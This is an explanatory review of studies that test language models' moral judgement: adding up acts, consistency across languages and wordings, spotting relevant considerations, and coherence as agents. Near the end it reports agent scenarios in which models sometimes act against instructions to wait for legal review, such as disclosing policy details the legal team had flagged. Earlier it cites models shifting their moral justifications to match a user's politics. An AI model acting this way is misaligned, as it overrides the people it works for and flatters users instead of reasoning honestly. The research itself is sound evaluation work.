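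These ratings are not enough to conclude that the models disregard hostility. The models produced all the ratings in one reply, so we can't tell whether the motive ratings influenced the character rating or the other way round. Many ratings were also at the top of the scale, which leaves less variation to analyse. If asked whether it matters that a whistleblower wanted to hurt a colleague, the models might well have answered yes.

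### Do models add up good and bad acts?

Much of the arithmetic behind asking both questions assumes that considerations add up. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* tests something close to this in ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The researchers asked the models to choose which of two people was morally better, rather than to answer on a rating scale. They first described each person by a single act and used the models' choices to give each of 229 acts an *Elo rating*, which is also used to rank chess players and in which a bigger lead means a better chance of winning. They then described each person by two acts, using 160 combinations, and rated those people in the same way. The models made 29,134 choices altogether.

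If a model simply adds its ratings of two acts, the sum should predict its rating of a person who did both. On average, the sum explained 73% of the variance in those ratings, with individual models ranging from 56% to 80%.

This is weaker support for adding than it seems, because the sum would predict ratings fairly well under almost any rule that takes both acts into account. Comparing people whose sums are equal is more informative. Each person in one group had done something extremely good and something slightly wrong. The researchers' examples of these levels are running into a burning building to save a stranger and punching a friend in an argument. Each person in the other group had done two slightly good things, such as returning a lost wallet. The average sums were 2,119.0 and 2,120.1, so a model that added would have rated the two groups about equally. All ten models rated the first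 group higher, by 35 points on average.

On the usual Elo scale, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time, so the effect is small. Some acts had won or lost every comparison, and their ratings may have understated how extreme they were. These acts don't account for the lead, which grew to 42.6 points when the researchers left them out.

They also showed five such comparisons to 25 people, whose choices matched the models' 62% of the time. All ten models favoured the same person in each comparison, so they agreed with one another far more than the people did.

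The result suggests that we can predict most of these models' answers about people with mixed records from their verdicts on single acts, but that these predictions will underrate the heroes. It doesn't support Dancy's view that there may be no fixed formula, because the extra credit for extreme acts appeared in every model, and a formula with a bonus for such acts might work well. The answers also show only which person the models rated as better, not whether an act counted, and they come from one wording of one question.

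### Does the answer survive translation?

A model's answers matter more if they reflect something stable in the model. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) gave four older models the MFQ-2 in eight languages, 100 times in each. The language changed the scores, more in some models than in others. For example, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.23 out of 5 for proportionality in English, French, Spanish and Russian, but 3.30 in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi.

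Some of the differences were tiny. GPT-3.5's equality scores for the same two groups of languages were 2.66 and 2.74, though the difference was statistically significant (p = .012). Repeating a question a hundred times makes it possible to detect even a small gap, but doesn't test whether the gap would remain if the translation changed slightly. The instructions also told the models not to explain themselves or use words such as "cannot" and "however", so they couldn't qualify their ratings. And since the MFQ-2 has no relevance items, these scores can't show whether language affects relevance answers and judgements differently.

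Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, looked at decisions instead. They gave moral dilemmas in six languages to 13 open models, which anyone can download. For one set of dilemmas, they scored how well the models matched the majority answer of native speakers of each language, with 1 as a perfect score. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The reasoning varied less than the decisions. The best-performing model's explanations were mostly utilitarian in five of the six languages.

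The native speakers had also filled in the MFQ-2, so Farid and colleagues could test whether people's values predicted the models' decisions. Care didn't predict them in any of the six languages. Fairness did in English and Spanish, but in opposite directions. This tests whether models adapt to the people who speak a language, not whether a model's own values match its decisions, because the questionnaire answers came from people. The researchers also gave the models a questionnaire, but they put the results in an appendix because earlier work had found such answers unreliable.

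### When "yes" doesn't mean yes

Sometimes a model's judgement appears to change when only its way of answering has changed. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1. The questions covered up to 105 short stories in six languages. They asked for verdicts in several forms and worded every question in two opposite ways, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?"

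Using both wordings makes it possible to separate a verdict from a habit. Let *a* be the share of replies that call the act wrong when the question says "wrong", and *b* the share that call it wrong when the question says "right":

judgement = (*a* + *b*) / 2

habit = (*a* − *b*) / 2

Suppose *a* is 60% and *b* is 80%. The judgement is then 70% and the habit is −10 percentage points, so the model leans towards "no" whatever the question. All the models tested leaned towards "no" in every language, by 11 points on average. When they had to choose between two statements, they also chose the second one listed slightly more often, as well as the one containing the word used in the question.

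Replies to negative questions were harder to interpret. In answer to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", both "yes" and "no" can introduce the same opinion, and languages differ in which one speakers use. Huang and colleagues scored each reply twice, once with a fixed rule applied to the opening word and once with another model judging the whole sentence. The two methods gave opposite verdicts in about 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative ones. Scoring only the opening word would therefore have shown many changes of verdict that never happened.

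A model's verdicts on the stories were steady across the other ways of asking and reading the answers, typically correlating at .90 or more. The same model's verdicts in two different languages correlated at .88, compared with .81 for two different models in the same language.

These results look much more reassuring than those of Farid and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. A model that gave the same verdicts in every language could still score badly in Hindi if most Hindi speakers disagreed with those verdicts, even if most English speakers agreed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the open models' scores also varied between translations of the same dilemmas. Model size may also matter, since the open models were mostly small. Only English and Chinese appeared in both studies, so we can't tell from the second whether larger models stay consistent in Hindi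 or Arabic.

### Can a rating be a belief?

*Large Language Model Psychometrics (2025)*, a review of attempts to apply psychological tests to models, warns that good results on moral tests don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. It cites work in which models changed their moral justifications to fit the political identity mentioned in the prompt. A model's rating might therefore show what it predicts a certain kind of person would say.

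Unstable ratings alone don't show that a model has no moral beliefs, because wording and order change people's answers too, and we don't conclude that people have none. A sensible minimum is that a rating should stay stable when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, and should help predict the model's other answers. The verdicts collected by Huang and colleagues do well on the first requirement. Huang and colleagues didn't test relevance questions in the same way, and relevance ratings might be less stable, since "how relevant" is vaguer than "wrong". For the second requirement, the evidence is little more than the pooled scores of two old models.

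Evidence from inside the models helps a little. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 open models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations for about 200 scenarios concerning one moral foundation, such as care, and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The result is a "direction", a pattern that tends to be stronger when the text is about care.

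They then tried these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models that hadn't yet been trained as assistants, the directions for all five foundations picked out the right posts better than chance, though in some cases only slightly. The patterns must therefore have come from learning to predict ordinary text, though later training changed their strength.

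The researchers also added a direction to a model's activations while it was answering the MFQ-2. Adding more of the care direction raised the care score and subtracting it lowered the score, both almost linearly. This worked for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The ratings therefore depend on something inside the model that also responds to moral content elsewhere, so they aren't arbitrary.

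That something could represent the topic of care rather than a conviction. Strengthening it might then make the model agree more with any statement that favours care, much as the prompt "You do not like to cause harm" raised GPT-3's score. The MFQ-2 doesn't ask about relevance, so the experiment also can't show whether a model distinguishes what is relevant from what is right overall.

A similar experiment could test whether a model treats the two questions as different. Researchers would find a direction for promises, strengthen it step by step, and ask at each step whether Ruth's promise counts against stopping and whether she was wrong to stop. If the model works like Ana, its rating of the promise should rise from the start, but its verdict should stay "fine" until the promise outweighs the stranger's need. The verdict should change later if the stranger's trouble is more serious. If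 the two answers always moved together, however serious the trouble was, the model would probably be treating them as the same question.

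## Can a language model reach a sound verdict and miss what matters?

Suppose a language model's verdict is that Ruth was right to stop for the stranger. Most people would probably agree. But the model may have produced that verdict only because stories about helping stranded drivers usually end in praise. It would then produce the same verdict if Ruth had promised to bring her friend insulin rather than to meet for coffee.

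Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026) that current tests can't rule this out. They distinguish moral performance, producing acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, the capacity to produce them on the basis of the considerations that matter. Joshua May, a philosopher on the team, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, and even to the *New York Times* ethics column's, which has led researchers to credit models with moral expertise. May thinks nobody has tests that would justify this, and he doesn't believe that current models are morally competent.

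Haas and colleagues' worry is known as the facsimile problem. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) describe it in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*: a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. Language models have plenty to imitate, because their training text includes the standard dilemmas and a great deal of commentary on them. When Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the wording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, the models' ratings matched people's significantly less well, though the size of the drop varied between models. We would expect this if the models had partly been repeating training text about the original scenarios.

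Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that models haven't seen before. They also want researchers to ask each question in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Finally, they want researchers to vary the details of each case. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. A competent model should change its answer when told about the party, but not when told what day of the week it is.

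The second check is easier to interpret than the first. If a model condemns a lie on Monday and approves of it on Tuesday, it has made a mistake. But a verdict can reasonably stay the same when something relevant changes. Ana, for example, would still approve of stopping if the stranger's trouble were a fifth less serious. A researcher who saw only her unchanged verdict might think she hadn't noticed the difference. To find out whether she had, the researcher would have to make a bigger change or ask her what mattered.

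### Five skills, scored separately

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked models what mattered in moral cases. They thought most test cases make this too easy, because the writer has usually left out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, chosen morally loaded words like "steal" and "lie", and set out a clear dilemma. A reader can then assume that every detail mentioned is relevant.

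For each case, respondents had to list the morally relevant features, give them weights adding up to 100, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help. In the first experiment, six models answered 12 cases from published research, and 22 members of the public answered three of those cases each. The researchers picked the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs, without knowing their source, and said which was better at each of the five tasks.

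The second experiment used 12 new cases, which mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and had less morally loaded language. This time the researchers also recruited 12 professional philosophers. The table shows how many of the six models did significantly better or worse than the members of the public.

| Task | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | 4 better | 3 worse |
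| Weighting them | 3 better | 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better | no difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | 1 better | no difference |
| Noticing missing information | 4 better | 1 better |

So models that had been good at identifying what mattered became worse at it than people, while their conclusions remained about as good as people's. This is some evidence that a model can reach a sound verdict and miss what matters. The change is modest, though Kilov and colleagues call it a striking reversal. Judging by the published coefficients, raters would have preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

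The cause of the change is also unclear. The researchers think that ordinary test cases overstate models' abilities because the details that matter have already been identified for them. But the second set of cases was also new, so the models couldn't have read them in training, and the human answers came from different people. All six models were compared with one hand-picked human answer per case, so better human answers would have made them all look worse.

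The hand-picking also affects the results for the philosophers, who did no better than the public on any of the five tasks. This surprised the researchers, but the public's answer to each case was chosen as the best of about five or six, while the philosophers' answer was the best of three.

The raters didn't agree strongly with one another either. On average, about 73% of those who compared the same two answers on the same task chose the more popular one. If eight people chose by tossing coins, the larger group would average about 64%. Some raters may also have responded to style. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind publication, features such as length and typos influenced how much people agreed with a moral justification. People also agreed less when they believed an AI had written it.

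### Can models write the philosophers' checklist?

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, judges analyses of dilemmas by written criteria instead of raters' preferences. Philosophers wrote a list of criteria for each of its 1,000 dilemmas. In a case about a patient who is reluctant to take medication, one criterion is that the analysis explains how refusing would leave the therapist without a clear path forward. Each criterion has a weight, and a language model checks which ones an analysis meets. Leading models scored only about 60% to 75%.

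Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had listed what a good analysis should cover, while the models had written a single analysis, and nobody fits every relevant point into one answer. So they asked models to write the same kind of list. For 100 dilemmas, an automated judge checked how much of the philosophers' list appeared in each model's list.

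| Model | Score for an ordinary analysis | Philosophers' criteria covered by the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models could evidently recognise many considerations that they left out of their analyses. Oddly, though, the last four models, which are small and old, did almost as well as the first three. Either recognising moral considerations is easy for language models, or the test can't distinguish a thoughtful list from a long and general one.

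The philosophers and the models also raised different considerations. In one dilemma, a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a beloved band after credible allegations against its singer. The philosophers listed that another journalist might write the feature anyway, and that the rest of the band may be blameless. GPT-5.4 missed both points but included two that the philosophers didn't list: the journalist is a lifelong fan and might be biased, and the investigation hasn't finished.

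To count such differences, Zhu and Lazar chose the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. Across comparisons with 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only the model had made and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made. Many of the models' extra points were about how to reason, for instance that an analysis should connect its reasons to its conclusion or admit uncertainty. This is good advice, but it doesn't count for or against an act. If we count only the points labelled as being about consequences, duties or roles, the models lead by 1,448 to 1,330. The philosophers more often mentioned effects on careers and institutions, and the models more often mentioned deception and dignity.

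Zhu and Lazar conclude that models identify and weigh moral considerations at least as well as experts. There is fairly good evidence that models can name most of what an expert names. To show that they match experts, we would also need to know how much of one philosopher's list a second philosopher would cover. The models' 89% would be remarkable if that figure were 70%, but they would still be behind if it were 95%. Longer lists also have more chances to cover a point, and GPT-5.4 averaged 36 criteria per dilemma in one sample, compared with the philosophers' 23. GPT-5.4 also helped decide which points were unique to each side, and it had the best ratio of any model.

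The last part of the study examines the low scores for ordinary analyses. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the philosophers' criteria as breaking MoReBench's own rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote those criteria, the average score for 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

Some of the original criteria were unreasonably narrow, but rewriting them also removed particular considerations. One had required an analysis to address "the bad precedent" of making a habit of ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version instead covers the significance of the therapist's recommendation, given the patient's worsening condition and reasons for hesitating. An analysis can now meet the criterion without mentioning precedent. That may be a fair way to grade the analysis, but it doesn't show whether the model noticed that precedent matters.

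### Why did two studies reach such different conclusions?

Better models probably don't explain the difference between the two studies' results. Most of the models in the later study are newer than those in the 2025 experiments, which are now well out of date. But Mistral 7B is older and much weaker than any model in the 2025 experiments, and its lists still covered 86% of the philosophers' criteria. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably have done well at that task too.

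The choice of cases probably matters more. MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully edited, like the published cases in the first 2025 experiment, where models also did at least as well as people. The two studies therefore roughly agree about edited cases. Zhu and Lazar didn't test unedited ones, and they accept that a model could write excellent criteria and still fail to work out what matters in a messier setting.

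The scoring also differed. In the 2025 study, a model could list every relevant feature and still lose because raters preferred the other answer's style. In the later study, a model got credit for each of the philosophers' points that it listed, and padding did not lower its score. Seth Lazar, who worked on both studies, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the first had too few cases and that irrelevant things like length and style often sway human raters.

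### A thousand cases with distractions

To find out whether distractions affect newer models, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, which cover all five of the original moral foundations in settings from private life to public institutions. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case. They then did so again after the researchers had made one of three kinds of irrelevant change:

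- They put an unrelated short story before the case, which could be positive, negative or neutral in tone.
- They had GPT-5.4 add irrelevant details to the case itself.
- They put an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot before the case.

The researchers compared each model only with itself, so they didn't need anyone to judge the lists. A separate model turned each feature into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for features with similar meanings. The researchers used these numbers to score how alike two features were, with 1 as a perfect match. For each feature in one list, they found the closest match in the other, then averaged the scores of these matches.

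Lists from the original and altered cases had average similarities of 0.80 to 0.86, while lists from two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. The number of features changed significantly in most tests, but the researchers think this was mainly a change of format, such as dividing one point into two. They also tested a model with only half a billion parameters, and its scores in several conditions fell to about the level of unrelated cases, so the method can detect failure when it is severe enough.

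The average score could easily miss a smaller failure. Suppose a model lists ten features of the original case. After the change, nine still match at 0.88, but the tenth has disappeared and its closest match is only 0.60. The average is 0.85, near the top of the range, even if the missing feature was the most important one. Having each model list the features of the same unaltered case twice would provide a ceiling to compare the scores with, as well as a floor. If those lists also scored about 0.86, the distractions had almost no effect, but if they scored 0.98, the effect was considerable.

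Stable answers can also be wrong. A model that never counts promises as relevant will leave Ruth's promise off its list whether or not a chat about holiday plans comes first. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary for noticing what matters, but not sufficient. They rely on earlier research to show that models do well on cases without distractions. Their example of the problem is a model that gives the same generic answer to everything. The comparison with unrelated cases should detect that model, since its lists for those cases would be just as similar, but it wouldn't detect a model that always leaves out promises.

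These results do not refute the 2025 ones, because a model can be consistent with itself and still worse than people. But they suggest another explanation for the 2025 results. If irrelevant details make a model's list longer or shorter without changing its content, raters sensitive to length may still prefer the human answer. Lazar now says that noticing what matters in written cases "basically seems solved", though he allows that the test may not be sensitive enough.

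### Who decides what is relevant?

Somebody has to decide which changes are irrelevant in a test like this. Two experts checked a sample of 30 cases and agreed almost completely that the added details didn't matter. Other details would be more controversial. The day of the week has nothing to do with whether a lie is wrong, but many observant Jews would think it matters a great deal if an employer asks somebody to work on a Saturday. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism, and suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require a joint global effort.

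Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. Lazar proposes asking instead whether an answer is reasonable, meaning that it is well argued and falls within the range that society accepts. This test doesn't require deciding which answer is correct, but it does require deciding where that range ends. The comparison with philosophers suggests that no single list should determine which points matter, since the models and the philosophers each made sensible points that the other had missed.

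### Does listing a consideration show that it had any influence?

A model might list Ruth's promise, explain that the stranger's need outweighs it, and still have reached its verdict without using either fact. People may do something similar. Hauser and colleagues suspected this when their participants struggled to justify their verdicts about the train cases. Lazar says that current models can easily produce ad hoc justifications for any side of a problem. He and Zhu accept that their results don't settle whether models make judgements for the right reasons.

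None of the three studies changed a consideration that a model had listed and checked whether its verdict changed. In Ruth's case, a researcher could make the promise more serious, from coffee to a job interview to insulin, and ask for a verdict in a new conversation each time. If the model still said that she was right to stop for directions even when her friend might die, the promise would seem to have no effect on its verdict, despite its earlier remarks. The researcher could also change details the model hadn't listed, such as the stranger's accent, and check whether the verdict changed.

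### Testing coherence without a moral standard

Libert and colleagues propose a version of this test that doesn't require anyone to say which verdict is right. They gave nine models the role of an agent that had to act or hold back. In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, an agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial company asks about its data policy, and the agent can answer or just send a link.

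The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with different wording and the same facts. They also raised the stakes in five steps, so that the leak, for example, eventually threatened a school. Each model faced every combination 100 times. The results give four scores, all with a maximum of 1:

- *Stability* falls when a model acts more often under one wording than another.
- *Monotonicity* falls when a model goes back and forth as the stakes rise. It is the overall change in how often the model acts, divided by the total movement. If the rate goes from 20% to 50%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the overall change is 60 points and the total movement is 80, which gives 0.75 before a correction for chance.
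- *Decisiveness* is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the five steps, where *p* is the share of runs in which the model acts. It is 0 if the model acts half the time and 1 if it always or never acts.
- *Pareto viability* comes from extra versions in which everyone affected prefers the same option and the relevant authorities allow it. It is 2*c* − 1, where *c* is how often the model picks that option.

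The total score is the fourth root of the product of all four scores, so a model that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall. The models' average totals across the scenarios ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. For eight of the nine models, there was at least one case where changing only the wording shifted how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest shift was 99 points.

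Models could score well while responding in opposite ways. Asked about the data policy, Claude Sonnet almost always gave the details and Kimi K2.6 usually just sent the link, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. Claude lost points because it sometimes still gave the details after the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to agents like these. Three scenarios are weak support for such a broad conclusion, especially since they designed each one so that both options were defensible. In such close cases, a new wording can reverse an agent's verdict by slightly changing the weight given to one consideration, as it can with people's verdicts on the runaway train. The agent would still list the same considerations, so the large shifts here are compatible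 with the stable lists in MORPH-1K. The shifts are still a problem for anyone who depends on the agent, because the phrasing of a message can determine whether the chemicals spill.

High scores wouldn't prove that a model has good values either. A model that cared only about its employer's profits could be stable, decisive and consistent as the stakes rose, and could still do the right thing whenever everyone agreed on what that was. This isn't an objection to the study, because the researchers present coherence as a minimum requirement. But they measured only what the agents did. If they also asked the agents, in separate runs, which facts counted for and against acting, they could find out whether a new wording had made a model overlook something or had only changed its decision in a close case.
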